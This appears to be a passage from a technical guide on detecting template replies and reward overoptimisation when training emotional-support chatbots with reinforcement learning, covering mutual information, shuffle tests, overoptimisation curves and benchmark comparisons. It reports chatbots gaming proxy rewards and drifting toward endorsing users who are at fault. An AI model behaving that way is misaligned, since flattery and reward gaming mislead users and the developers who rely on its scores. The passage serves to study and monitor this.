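The cause resembles the lock-in described earlier. Users' opening messages gave little indication of what they wanted, and the chatbot rarely tried challenging anyone, so GRPO seldom had a challenging reply to compare with an endorsing one. When Zhang and colleagues told the chatbot each user's goal during training, it adapted to that goal. It endorsed nearly all the validation-seekers and was less likely than the untrained model to endorse other users who were at fault.

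This weakens the claim that RLVER's reward teaches a chatbot when to use each strategy. The same drift could even look like progress on RLVER's plots, where agreeing with the user's view counts as deep empathy. But Zhang and colleagues measured endorsement rather than the eleven strategies, and their main runs lasted only 100 steps, so they can't show how much of the published rise in deep empathy was agreement.

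Their repeat runs also show how much chance can matter. Two runs with RLVER's own mix of users differed only in their random seed, but one raised endorsement among at-fault writers who had asked for honesty by 13.4 points and the other by 6.4. Each of RLVER's strategy curves comes from a single run.

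## Telling a template from a skill in strategy data

A chatbot that praises everyone and a chatbot that praises only the users who want it can produce the same strategy curve. A developer can tell them apart only by splitting every curve by what the user needs.

### Splitting the curves by need

In this invented example, half of the users want praise for something they did and half want a critical analysis of a problem. Two checkpoints each use praise in 40% of turns.

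| | Users who want praise | Users who want analysis | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Checkpoint B | 75% | 5% | 40% |

The total curve is flat from A to B, although B has learned whom to praise and A hasn't.

This split is easy to make in simulation because the developer knows each user's need. In SAGE, the hidden intention applies to the whole dialogue, so one label covers every turn. EMPA rates each simulated user's three needs before the conversation starts, so a developer could group users by their largest need.

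Splitting the data by hidden intention requires more dialogues. RLVER's test set has 11 to 15 scenarios for each intention. Twelve dialogues of eight turns give 96 turns, so a frequency of 40% would have a margin of error of about ±10 percentage points, and more if turns within a dialogue are similar. Merging the eight intentions into two groups, emotional support and help with thinking, gives steadier curves, but it would hide a chatbot that praises people who only want to vent.

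Wang and colleagues claimed that RLVER's chatbot had learned when to give advice. Advice curves split by users' needs would test this, but they published only pooled curves. In the closest published example, from September 2026, Huang and colleagues labelled replies from several finished chatbots and calculated how often each strategy appeared with each user emotion. A chatbot trained with MICA, a method that gives credit to individual turns, mostly paraphrased, whatever the user felt. The RLVER chatbot used more advice, validation and offers of help, and its choices varied more with the emotion. Yet MICA scored 52.1 on EMPA's overall index and RLVER 26.1, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, so a higher score can go with less variation between users.

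A user's emotion only roughly indicates what they need, because two equally sad users may want different things. A user's emotion in the fifth turn also depends partly on what the chatbot did in the first four.

### Mutual information

With eleven strategies and eight needs, the split produces 88 curves. Mutual information reduces them to one number per checkpoint, which measures how much knowing the need helps to predict the strategy:

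*I*(*S*; *N*) = Σ *p*(*s*, *n*) log₂ [*p*(*s*, *n*) / (*p*(*s*) *p*(*n*))].

Here *p*(*s*, *n*) is the share of turns that pair strategy *s* with need *n*, and *p*(*s*) and *p*(*n*) are the shares of all turns with that strategy and with that need. If strategy and need are unrelated, *p*(*s*, *n*) equals *p*(*s*) × *p*(*n*), so every logarithm is 0 and the total is 0. The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

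For checkpoint B, the calculation has four terms.

| Kind of turn | Actual share | Share if unrelated | Term in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise, user wants praise | 0.375 | 0.20 | +0.340 |
| Praise, user wants analysis | 0.025 | 0.20 | −0.075 |
| No praise, user wants praise | 0.125 | 0.30 | −0.158 |
| No praise, user wants analysis | 0.475 | 0.30 | +0.315 |

The terms add up to 0.42 bits. For checkpoint A, the actual shares equal those expected if praise were unrelated to what users want, so the total is 0. A chatbot that praises in 40% of turns could reach at most 0.61 bits, by praising in 80% of turns with users who want it and never with the others.

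Strategy entropy can't separate these checkpoints. Entropy splits into two parts,

*H*(*S*) = *I*(*S*; *N*) + *H*(*S* | *N*),

where *H*(*S* | *N*) is the variety that remains among users with the same need. Counting only praise and no praise, both checkpoints have a total entropy of 0.97 bits. In A, all of it is variety among users with the same need. In B, 0.42 bits follow the need and 0.55 don't.

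Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, applied the same decomposition to models trained by reinforcement learning on puzzles, mathematics, web shopping and similar tasks. They found that a model's written reasoning could stay varied while depending less on the problem, and called this template collapse. Mutual information between problem and reasoning fell before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. Across training runs, their best measure of mutual information correlated with success at +0.39, while the entropy measures correlated at −0.11 to −0.14. The positive correlation is modest, but the early fall in mutual information is a good reason to plot it during training.

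One method that needs no labels tests whether the model's own probabilities can match a piece of reasoning to the problem that produced it. In emotional support, this could miss a template, because a reply that mentions "your manager" is easy to match to its user even if the chatbot praises every user. Comparing labelled strategies with users' needs avoids this mistake. This comparison is a recommendation rather than an established method, because no published study of emotional-support training appears to have used it.

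Mutual information also doesn't show whether a chatbot matches its strategies to the right needs. A chatbot that praised 5% of the time with users who wanted praise and 75% of the time with users who wanted analysis would score 0.42 bits too. A developer should therefore read the score alongside how often the chatbot uses each strategy for each need.

### Sampling error

In a finite sample, chance differences between needs push the estimate above zero even if the chatbot pays no attention to need. The inflation is roughly

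(strategies − 1)(needs − 1) / (2 × turns × ln 2).

With 11 strategies, 8 needs and 240 turns, this is 70 / 332.7, or about 0.21 bits. With 800 turns, it falls to about 0.06 bits.

The formula assumes that turns are independent, but turns in the same dialogue aren't. A chatbot that starts a dialogue with praise may keep praising, so 240 turns from 30 dialogues carry less information than 240 turns from 240 dialogues. The real inflation is therefore larger than the formula predicts, and the developer can measure it by shuffling the needs.

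### The shuffle test

1. Calculate the mutual information between strategy and need at a checkpoint.
2. List the need of every dialogue, shuffle the list, and give each dialogue the need that lands next to it. All turns in a dialogue share the new need, and each need covers as many dialogues as before.
3. Calculate the mutual information again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a thousand times.
5. Subtract the average of the shuffled values from the real value. The result estimates the mutual information without the inflation.
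6. Count the shuffles that reached the real value or more, add 1, and divide by 1,001. This is the *p*-value, roughly the chance of so high a value if strategy and need were unrelated.

Suppose the shuffled values average 0.24 bits. A checkpoint with a real value of 0.35 has a corrected value of 0.11, and if only 4 shuffles reach 0.35, *p* is 0.005. Another checkpoint has a real value of 0.27, but 180 shuffles reach that value, so *p* is 0.18. The 0.27 is weak evidence of adaptation, even though it may look reasonably high on a plot.

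Shuffling single turns instead of whole dialogues can make a chance match look like strong evidence. A chatbot might decide at random, at the start of each dialogue, whether to praise in every turn or never. Suppose the developer runs four dialogues of ten turns, two for each of two needs, and the chatbot happens to praise in exactly the two where the user wanted it. The mutual information is 1 bit. If the developer shuffles the 40 turns separately, almost no shuffle will reach that value, so the evidence will look very strong. But there are only six ways to assign the needs to the four dialogues, and two of them give 1 bit, so the probability of getting this value by chance is one in three. For the same reason, if the developer runs a scenario several times, each shuffle should assign the same need to all the dialogues from that scenario.

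The formula for mutual information assumes one label per turn, so when replies use several strategies, the developer can calculate it separately for each strategy, counting only whether the strategy appears. With eight needs and 240 turns, the inflation for one strategy is only about 0.02 bits. However, eleven strategies mean eleven tests, and if these were independent, there would be a 43% chance that at least one fell below *p* = 0.05 by luck. To correct for this, the developer can record the highest of the eleven values in each shuffle and compare the real values with those.

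A low result could mean that the chatbot uses a template or that the sample is too small. Two comparisons help show which. One of the fixed-reply chatbots from the reward tests should score about zero after correction. The checkpoint under test, with the hidden intention added to its instructions, should score well above zero if it can adapt. If its score stays low, the chatbot may lack the skill even when it knows the need, or the test may need more dialogues.

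*From Empathy to Personalized Empathy* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment that shuffled the chatbot's notes about each user's past conversations instead of the labels. Replies averaged 4.34 out of 5 with the right notes, 4.20 with no notes, and 3.47 with another user's notes. The drop shows that the chatbot used the notes, but not that it changed strategy. A reply that mentions the wrong job or illness would lose points even if its strategy stayed the same.

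### When dialogue length or topic mimics adaptation

Some templates pass the shuffle test. Suppose a chatbot gives every user four turns of sympathy followed by four turns of advice. Users who want sympathy leave after the fourth turn, and users who want advice stay for all eight. Sympathy then makes up 100% of the turns in the short dialogues and 50% in the long ones. If the two needs are equally common, the mutual information is 0.25 bits, even though the chatbot followed the same script with everyone.

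Comparing users at the same turn removes this effect. In the example, all users receive sympathy in turn 3, so the mutual information there is 0. But calculating each turn separately leaves less data for each estimate. Even splitting 240 turns into an early and a late half doubles the inflation, from 0.21 to 0.42 bits. It's simpler to run every test dialogue for the same number of turns, as Huang and colleagues did during training, with eight turns each.

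The topic of a conversation can cause a similar problem. If most users who want advice have trouble at work and most who want comfort have lost someone, a chatbot could react to the topic and appear to recognise the need. Pairs of scenarios with the same persona and background but different hidden intentions address this. The opening messages may then be nearly identical, so the chatbot has to find out what the user wants.

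### Inferring the needs of real users

Developers have no record of a real user's hidden intention, so the most direct way to learn what the user wants is to ask before the conversation starts and keep the answer from the chatbot. Where that isn't possible, the developer has to infer what the user needs.

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) inferred whether people wanted to vent or get advice based on the forum they posted in. The researchers took 2,991 Reddit posts, about half from venting forums and half from advice forums, and left out posts that contained words such as "venting" or "advice". GPT-5.6 then replied to each post under three instructions. Its replies to venting posts were 0.58 standard deviations more soothing than its replies to advice posts, and they endorsed the writer's view of events more, by 0.31 standard deviations. The endorsement gap shrank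 to 0.23 after the researchers adjusted for post length, negative emotion, conflict with other people and topic.

GPT-5.6's strategy therefore depended on the kind of post, so the mutual information between strategy and need would be above zero. It is less clear whether this is skill. More comfort seems right for someone who is venting, but Chi and colleagues warn that more endorsement could strengthen an angry or hopeless interpretation of events. They also measured only the first reply to each post. And the forum someone posts in is only a rough guide to what they need, since some people who vent would welcome advice.

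A language model can estimate the need from the user's messages. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) includes a prompt for rating how far the user is seeking emotional support, information and guidance, or practical help. The ratings are treated as probabilities that can all be high at once. This suits users better than a single label, because many people want both comfort and advice. Zheng and colleagues inferred users' personalities from their past conversations, and told the model to base its conclusions on specific events. Personality changes slowly, though, and the same person may want comfort one day and a plan the next.

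Errors in the inferred needs make a skilled chatbot look more like a template. Suppose the developer in the checkpoint B example infers the need correctly for 80% of users. Among users labelled as wanting praise, the measured frequency of praise is 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 5% = 61%. Among those labelled as wanting analysis, it's 19%. The mutual information falls from 0.42 to 0.14 bits, so mislabelling one user in five removes two thirds of it. Errors in labelling the strategies usually lower it further.

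Giving the chatbot's replies to the model that infers needs can have the opposite effect. The model may infer that a user wanted advice because the chatbot gave some, and strategy and need would then match even if the chatbot had chosen its strategies at random. Developers should therefore give the model only the user's messages, preferably those from before the chatbot's first reply. They can estimate both kinds of error by running the same procedure on simulated users, whose needs are known.

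### Splitting by turn

A skilled chatbot should also adapt as a conversation goes on. It's often unclear what the user wants at the first reply, so mutual information should start low and rise as the user reveals more. If mutual information stays near zero in later turns, the chatbot isn't using what the user has revealed.

Huang and colleagues found a change of this kind in the rubrics that their trained rubric generator wrote for each turn. In early turns, the rubrics gave most weight to recognising and validating the user's feelings. This weight gradually fell, and from around turn 8 the rubrics gave more weight to understanding the user's situation. They also gave more weight to feelings when the user's emotion was negative. Before the generator learned from human preferences, its rubrics put understanding first at almost every turn and for almost every emotion.

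These results show what the reward favoured, not what the chatbot did. An average over turns also can't show whether the rubrics adapted to the user, since rubrics that followed only the turn number would produce the same curve. The variation with emotion is better evidence, but if users are more upset at the start, the patterns across turns and emotions could have the same cause. Comparing users with different emotions at the same turn would show whether emotion matters independently of turn number.

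Zhan and colleagues found that 27% of the strategies human supporters used in one reply appeared again in their next reply, compared with 50% to 56% for three older language models. The human supporters used about two of the ten strategies per reply, so random choice would give about 20%. In the conversations with language models, more repetition was weakly correlated with less willingness to talk to the chatbot again (−0.29).

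In *AROMA*, Ting, Pan and colleagues (2026) labelled the main role of each supporter turn, such as exploring, affirming or directing, in 7,515 conversations. The role changed between consecutive supporter turns 62% of the time in conversations between people, 36% between a person and an AI, and 52% between two AIs. The person-AI group includes a large Chinese dataset in which human counsellors wrote the supporter's side and a language model rewrote the client's, so the 36% doesn't measure AI supporters alone.

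Repetition is a reliable sign of a template only if the developer also measures it separately for each need. In the running example, suppose that each turn is independent of the previous one for a given need.

| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of praise after a turn with praise | 40% | 71% |
| Chance of praise after a turn without praise | 40% | 20% |

Checkpoint B looks far more repetitive only because it keeps praising the users who want praise. Among those users, the chance of praise is 75% whether or not the previous turn contained any. A developer should calculate both rows separately for each need. If a gap between them remains, the chatbot is repeating itself for some reason other than the need.

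A chatbot that changes strategy often isn't necessarily skilled, since it may be following a fixed order or choosing at random. To detect a fixed order, the developer can have the same simulated user ask for advice in turn 2 in half of the dialogues and in turn 5 in the other half. A skilled chatbot should start giving advice soon after the request, while one with a fixed order will give it at the same point in both.

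### Signatures of a template

Two more measurements help to interpret the split curves. The first is fit, the share of turns in which the reply uses a strategy that suits the user's need. Each SAGE user's background describes which kinds of reply help, so the developer can list the suitable strategies for each need before looking at any results.

The other measure is how much each strategy contributes to the emotion score, calculated separately for each user need. Suppose praise raises the score by 6 points for users who want it and lowers it by 2 for users who want analysis. Checkpoint A praises both groups equally, so the pooled contribution of praise is +2, even though it lowers the score for half of the users. At checkpoint B, the pooled contribution is +5.5. Praise still has the same effect on each group, and the contribution rose only because a larger share of the praise went to users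 who want it.

The table lists four patterns that a template can produce. Each also has an innocent explanation, so the last column suggests a check that can tell the two apart. None of these checks has a published track record in this setting.

| Pattern | How a template produces it | Innocent explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strategy rises for all needs | The chatbot has found a move that pays with everyone | The untrained chatbot offered too little of something most people welcome, such as sympathy | Look only at turns after the user has asked for something else. The strategy should become less common there if the chatbot is adapting |
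| Fit falls while the reward rises | The chatbot earns its reward from something other than meeting the need | The list of suitable strategies is too narrow | Ask people who know the hidden intention to read replies that the list marks as unsuitable |
| Contribution is positive only for some needs | The chatbot uses the strategy on everyone, and it helps only some of them | The strategy suits only some needs, and the chatbot is learning where to use it | Compare frequency with contribution. Use should shift towards the needs where the strategy helps |
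| Strategies follow a fixed order | The chatbot runs through the same routine with every user | Good support often moves from exploring to comforting to action | Change the turn in which the user reveals the need, or start with a user who has already explained everything and wants advice |

The innocent explanation in the last row is common because some developers teach the order deliberately. For example, *PEER* (2025) creates example dialogues with a prompt that divides support into exploration, reassurance and action, and suggests strategies for each stage. A model trained on such dialogues could follow that order without finding a shortcut in the reward. If the untrained checkpoint already follows the order, the developer should check whether training made it more rigid.

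For the first row, the right amount of a strategy also depends on the setting. Among the human supporters that Ting and colleagues studied, affirming was the main role in 42% of turns in peer support but 14% in counselling. A chatbot that affirms in 40% of turns may therefore be behaving like an ordinary peer supporter.

Strategy labels can also hide adaptation in the content. Checkpoint A might praise both groups equally often, but praise one group's courage in speaking up and the other's willingness to hear criticism. Ting and colleagues' coding rules include a useful test for this, which is to replace the details in the user's message with unrelated ones and see whether the reply still makes sense. "That takes courage" would still make sense after almost any replacement. They used the test to separate restating from simple acknowledgement, but a developer could apply it to a sample of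 praise from each checkpoint. If the share of replies that still make sense rises during training, the praise is becoming more generic.

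## Other measurements to plot during training

Strategy data can show that a chatbot treats everyone alike, but not whether its support is getting better or worse, so a developer should also plot an independent score, repetition, and reply length. With some reward models, a developer can also count outliers, which are replies unlike anything the chatbot wrote before training.

### The trained score and an independent score

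In overoptimisation, training keeps raising the proxy reward after performance on the real aim has stopped improving. The proxy reward and an independent score rise together at first, then the independent score falls while the proxy reward keeps rising.

Lambert's textbook chapter *Over Optimization* distinguishes reward hacking from overfitting, where the training data are too narrow. More varied practice conversations can reduce overfitting, but they don't correct a reward that favours the wrong replies.

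The independent score has to come from something that training doesn't use. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers split a set of human preferences in half and built a reward model from each half. They trained a chatbot on one reward model and tracked its score on the other. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first no longer carried over to the second. For a chatbot trained with a simulated user, the independent score could come from users played by a different language model.

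### The formula from 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave the first formula for this rise and fall. Their experiment is now history, and it was synthetic. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, stood in for human raters and labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, then used PPO to train GPT-3 models against the proxies. The gold score followed

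*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*), where *d* = √KL.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from the starting model. It is the average, over the trained model's replies, of log(probability now / probability at the start). If every reply the model now writes is 20 times as likely as it was at the start, KL is log 20, or about 3. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. A larger α means faster early gains, and a larger β means an earlier peak.

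The gold score peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the score behaves as follows.

| Distance *d* | KL | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 (peak) |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |

Without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so *d* grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Within a single run, a developer can therefore plot scores against steps and expect a curve shaped much like the one against *d*. Gold scores peaked at almost the same KL for models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early.

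The gap between the two scores can widen while the chatbot improves, so widening alone doesn't prove that training is doing harm. Suppose the proxy equals the true score plus random noise, both the true score and the noise are normally distributed, and the noise accounts for a fifth of the proxy's variance. Each 10-point rise in the proxy then brings an 8-point rise in the true score on average. Gao and colleagues point out that this kind of noise can't make the true score fall, so a fall means that something else is wrong with the proxy.

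KL is also a poor way to detect templates. Suppose the starting model opened 2% of its replies with a certain phrase and the trained model opens all of them with it. That change can add as little as log 50, or about 3.9 nats, to the KL per reply. Gao and colleagues warn that a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour greatly while KL stays low, and that other changes can raise KL without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward score.

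### What work from 2025 and 2026 adds

The same rise and fall has appeared in later experiments outside the synthetic set-up. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained four open models with PPO and had GPT-4 compare their replies with those of the starting models. With a standard reward model, the trained models' win rate dropped markedly late in training.

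Rubric rewards, which several emotional-support projects use, can fail in the same way. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical questions peaked at 31.2% on an independent score around step 240. By step 600, that score had fallen, while the proxy score had risen to 72%. On science questions, the independent score fell 22 points from its peak.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain also depends on the amount of preference data. It grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model and *K* is the KL allowed. When log *M* is the smaller term, going from 100,000 to 1 million comparisons raises the gain by only about 10%. Their gold scorer was again a language model, and they selected or reweighted replies instead of running reinforcement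 learning. The formula can't set a KL limit for a system like RLVER, because a simulated user scores the replies directly and there are no human comparisons to count.

The peak can come early, late or not at all:

- **Early:** In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), models overoptimised a proxy trained only on numerical scores within 200 steps. This happened again each time the researchers updated the proxy.
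- **Late:** The researchers behind *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) saw no clear overoptimisation in a pilot, so they set their main runs at 600 steps. A short run with no peak may simply have ended too soon.
- **No visible peak:** In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model's accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 of a 476-step run. The proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 over the same steps.

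The legal model's logged KL was only 0.007 at step 45, so a developer watching KL would have seen nothing alarming. KL values are hard to compare between projects, though, because some training software averages them over tokens instead of whole replies.

*Better Call Reward* also plots the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over a moving window of training examples. The correlation stayed near zero and was often negative. In emotional support, a developer could check at each checkpoint whether the dialogues that the simulated user scored highest also did well on the independent score. However, the correlation can fall even when the chatbot is doing well, because once most users reach the top of the emotion scale, the remaining differences are small and mostly noise.

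These curves are necessary even if the judge was accurate before training. The survey of reward hacking by Wang and colleagues describes judges that reason before they score. These judges beat simpler ones on validation tests, but their advantage shrank, and often reversed, when researchers used their scores to train models.

The main weakness of an independent score is that it may favour the same template. In the Reddit study described earlier, people rated the language models' formulaic replies above the human ones. If both scorers rate a template highly, both curves will rise.

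### Token entropy and repetition

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Token entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. The formula is the same as for strategy entropy, with each token's probability in place of a strategy's share and logarithms to base 2. If only four tokens are possible and they are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If one of the four has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, it is 0.24 bits. Developers average the entropy over all the tokens in a set of replies.

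Entropy collapse is a large fall in average entropy during reinforcement learning. The model's samples become nearly identical, so GRPO has little to compare.

In *COMPEER*, the first version of *PEER*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report what looks like this problem in emotional support. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and noticed that its replies grew more repetitive late in training. They linked this to the entropy collapse that other researchers had described. Their explanation is plausible but untested, because they gave only end-of-training scores and no curve for repetition or entropy.

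The scores do show less variety after reinforcement learning. "Expression" is the measure that the researchers use for variety.

| Training | Expression | Average of all ratings | SAGE emotion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example dialogues only | 76.0 | 77.4 | 19.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, two separate reward models | 63.1 | 77.7 | 29.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, one combined reward model | 64.9 | 79.7 | 36.2 |

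Wang, Liu and colleagues call the decline slight, but it is 11 to 13 points. The average hides it because other ratings rose.

They later added a penalty for repetition, based on two measures that a developer can also plot. Both use cosine similarity, which compares the numerical representations of two texts. A value of 1 means that the representations point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are unrelated. For reply *o*ᵢ in a group of *G* replies to the same conversation, the measures are

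similarity within the group = Σ cos(*o*ᵢ, *o*ⱼ) / (*G* − 1), summed over the other replies *o*ⱼ,

similarity to the history = Σ cos(*o*ᵢ, *u*) / |*H*|, summed over the |*H*| earlier messages *u*.

The conversation history includes the user's messages, so a reply that restates the user's problem well can count as repetitive. Comparing each reply only with the chatbot's own earlier replies makes more sense for monitoring.

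As with strategy entropy, a developer should compare repeated replies to the same user with replies to different users, but here the replies should come from the same turn in each conversation. The values below are invented.

| Chatbot | Same user | Different users |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Skilled | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Uses a template | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Token entropy has the same weakness, since it falls both when a chatbot assigns high probability to the right reply and when it settles on a stock one. It can also stay high in a chatbot that has learned a template, as in the template collapse described earlier. In RLVER, Wang and colleagues included an entropy term in training to encourage varied output. With such a term, a chatbot could keep varying its wording while always offering the same reassurance.

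Similarity between users can miss a template too, because details such as "your manager" make stock replies look different. Strategy labels would catch this.

### Reply length

Longer replies often earn higher scores from language-model judges, so developers routinely check whether training has merely made a chatbot wordier. RLVER plots the emotion score and the number of generated tokens throughout training, using 30 of the 100 test scenarios. With PPO, the version with a reasoning step ended with an emotion score of 79.7, and the version without it ended with 56.7. The version with reasoning wrote less at first, and its token count rose only after its score was higher than the other version's. With GRPO, the version with reasoning wrote less than the version without it for most of training.

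Wang and colleagues conclude that the chatbot learned empathy "strategically, not via verbose reward hacking". The curves support the part about verbosity, because if longer replies had produced the higher scores, length should have risen before the scores did. But the curves are little help in detecting templates, which can be as short as "You're not alone" or the "bye" that Meta's assistant overused.

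Removing the reward for length may also leave other shortcuts in place. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested a length correction in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. The correction didn't reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

Reply length is still worth plotting because it can show whether replies are growing to cover every possible need. The developer should count the words the user sees separately from any private reasoning. Within each checkpoint, the developer can also check whether longer replies bring larger rises in the emotion score. If they do, the simulated user may be rewarding length, even if average length hasn't changed yet.

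### Outliers inside the reward model

Miao and colleagues designed a reward model that can flag suspicious replies during training. It turns each reply into a short list of numbers, called a latent representation, and calculates the reward from that. Training pushes the model to keep information that predicts people's preferences and discard the rest. Detection then takes four steps:

1. Collect replies from the chatbot before reinforcement learning, and calculate the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of their representations *s*.
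2. For each new reply, calculate the squared Mahalanobis distance, *D*² = (*s* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*s* − μ).
3. Find the probability that an ordinary reply would be at least this far from the mean, assuming that the original representations are normally distributed.
4. Flag the reply if that probability is below 0.01, and plot the share of flagged replies.

The covariance matrix adjusts for how much the original replies vary in each direction. Suppose the representation has two unrelated numbers with means of 0 and standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A reply at (3, 0) has a *D*² of 2.25, while one at (0, 3) has a *D*² of 36. The cutoff is 9.21, so only the second is an outlier, although both are 3 units from the centre.

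Miao and colleagues tested this with four language models on 15 datasets. GPT-4 separately identified hacked replies based on excessive caution, irrelevance and wordy or repetitive text, and those replies were consistently outliers. With standard reward models, the share of outliers stayed low early in training and later rose sharply.

The method can't be applied directly to a simulated user, because a language model that reports an emotion score hasn't learned this kind of representation. Miao and colleagues also found that outliers in an ordinary reward model didn't reliably indicate hacking. A developer could train the type of reward model Miao and colleagues used as a separate monitor, using preferences between emotional-support replies, but would need to validate that monitor too.

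Even then, the monitor could miss templates. If the starting model already used stock sympathy often, those replies would lie near the centre of its distribution, so training could make them universal without producing any outliers. The share of outliers might even fall. The monitor could also flag real improvement. If the starting model was poor, as RLVER's was, a much better reply might look very different from anything it wrote. Similarity between replies to different users is a better warning sign here because it rises when replies become more alike, whether or not they resemble the starting model's.

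### A plotting routine

No published study has established sample sizes or stopping thresholds for template replies in emotional support, so the numbers recommended below are judgements informed by the experiments above.

RLVER's curves show why 30 scenarios are too few. The table compares them with the full test.

| Run | Score on 30 scenarios | Score on all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no reasoning step | 56.7 | 61.7 |
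| PPO, reasoning step | 79.7 | 79.2 |
| GRPO, reasoning step | 83.8 | 72.0 |

GRPO with reasoning does better than PPO with reasoning on the smaller set but worse on the larger one. The 83.8 was also the highest point Wang and colleagues recorded, and picking the highest point on a noisy curve favours lucky results.

If final scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, the 95% margin of error for the mean score is about ±11 points with 30 scenarios, ±6 with 100 and ±4 with 200. A reasonable default is 200 fixed scenarios held out of training, with 25 for each of RLVER's eight hidden intentions. The curve for each intention will still be rough, with a margin of about ±12 points.

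If the scenarios stay the same, the developer can compare checkpoints scenario by scenario, which removes much of the noise. To get error bars, the developer can resample the scenarios with replacement a thousand times and recalculate each measure every time, keeping dialogues whole as in the shuffle test. These error bars don't cover differences between training runs, so important comparisons need runs with at least three random seeds.

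Because damage can start early, the developer should test the model before training, every 10 steps up to step 50, and every 25 steps after that. A 350-step run then has 18 checkpoints and needs 3,600 test dialogues. For entropy and similarity, the chatbot should also write four replies to each of the same 100 saved conversations at every checkpoint. Otherwise, these measures could change just because the conversations went differently.

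| Curve | Source | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and independent scores | 200 test dialogues | The independent score falls while the trained score rises |
| Mutual information between strategy and need, and fit | 200 test dialogues | Either falls |
| Similarity between different users | 100 saved conversations | It rises by more than its margin of error |
| Token entropy | 100 saved conversations | It drops below half its starting value |
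| Visible words per reply | 200 test dialogues | The median doubles |
| Share of outliers, if the reward model allows it | 100 saved conversations | It exceeds the share among fresh replies from the starting model |

Entropy, length and outliers can change for too many harmless reasons to justify stopping a run by themselves. A warning from any of them is a reason to read about 50 randomly chosen replies to users with different needs.

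Training should stop if either of two patterns appears at two checkpoints in a row. In the first, the trained score rises while the independent score is below its peak by more than the margin of error. In the second, the trained score rises while replies to different users become more similar and the mutual information between strategy and need falls. Training should stop for the second pattern even if the independent score is still rising, because both scorers may give the template high scores.

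Before acting on a fall from the peak score, the developer should retest the peak checkpoint on new dialogues, because the best of 18 equally good checkpoints would probably score 2 or 3 points too high by luck. If the retest still shows a fall, the developer should find out what the reward was favouring, then resume training from the checkpoint before the fall began.

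## Testing checkpoints with new judges, new simulated users and people

After choosing a checkpoint, a developer can best check whether it is skilled by testing it with something that played no part in training, such as a new judge, a new simulated user, a different benchmark, or people. The more the test differs from the training set-up, the more convincing a good result is. But a bad result also becomes harder to interpret, because a chatbot can fail at a new task for reasons unrelated to templates.

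### Three judges on three benchmarks

In September 2026, Huang and colleagues compared RLVER with the untrained Qwen model it started from, with MICA, and with their own method, CARE, which rewrites the rubric at every turn. All four chatbots share a 7-billion-parameter base. Three language models judged them on three benchmarks: the Sentient Benchmark, which uses RLVER's training simulator; EMPA, which scores how well a whole dialogue meets a simulated user's needs; and EQBench3, which combines role-play with analysis of written conversations.

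| Benchmark | Judge | Untrained | RLVER | MICA | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentient Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1 | 46.5 | 79.0 | 91.4 |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.6 | 53.1 | 83.5 | 98.9 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 31.9 | 65.0 | 82.5 | 96.5 |
| EMPA | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.4 | 26.1 | 52.1 | 95.8 |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 16.0 | 14.7 | 28.1 | 83.5 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 23.0 | 19.2 | 25.4 | 38.4 |
| EQBench3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 42.5 | 44.2 | 51.5 | 55.9 |
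| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 43.4 | 44.0 | 51.9 | 59.6 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 35.1 | 37.7 |

Some judges are stricter than others, so it is useful to compare a trained chatbot with the untrained one under the same judge. On the Sentient Benchmark, RLVER gains 37, 46 and 33 points under three different judges. The 46-point gain is with Gemini as the judge, although a DeepSeek model played the users during training, so RLVER can't have learned only the quirks of DeepSeek models.

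When GPT-5.5 scored the dialogues on this benchmark, the share that ended below 10 fell from 36% to 1%, but none of RLVER's dialogues reached the top of the scale. Soothing replies that suit everyone moderately well would produce this pattern. A strict judge would too, and GPT-5.5 put even MICA's users at the top in fewer than 6% of dialogues.

The gains mostly disappear on the other two benchmarks. On EQBench3, RLVER differs from the untrained model by less than 2 points under every judge. On EMPA it gains 11 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro but loses 1 with Gemini and 4 with GPT-5.5.

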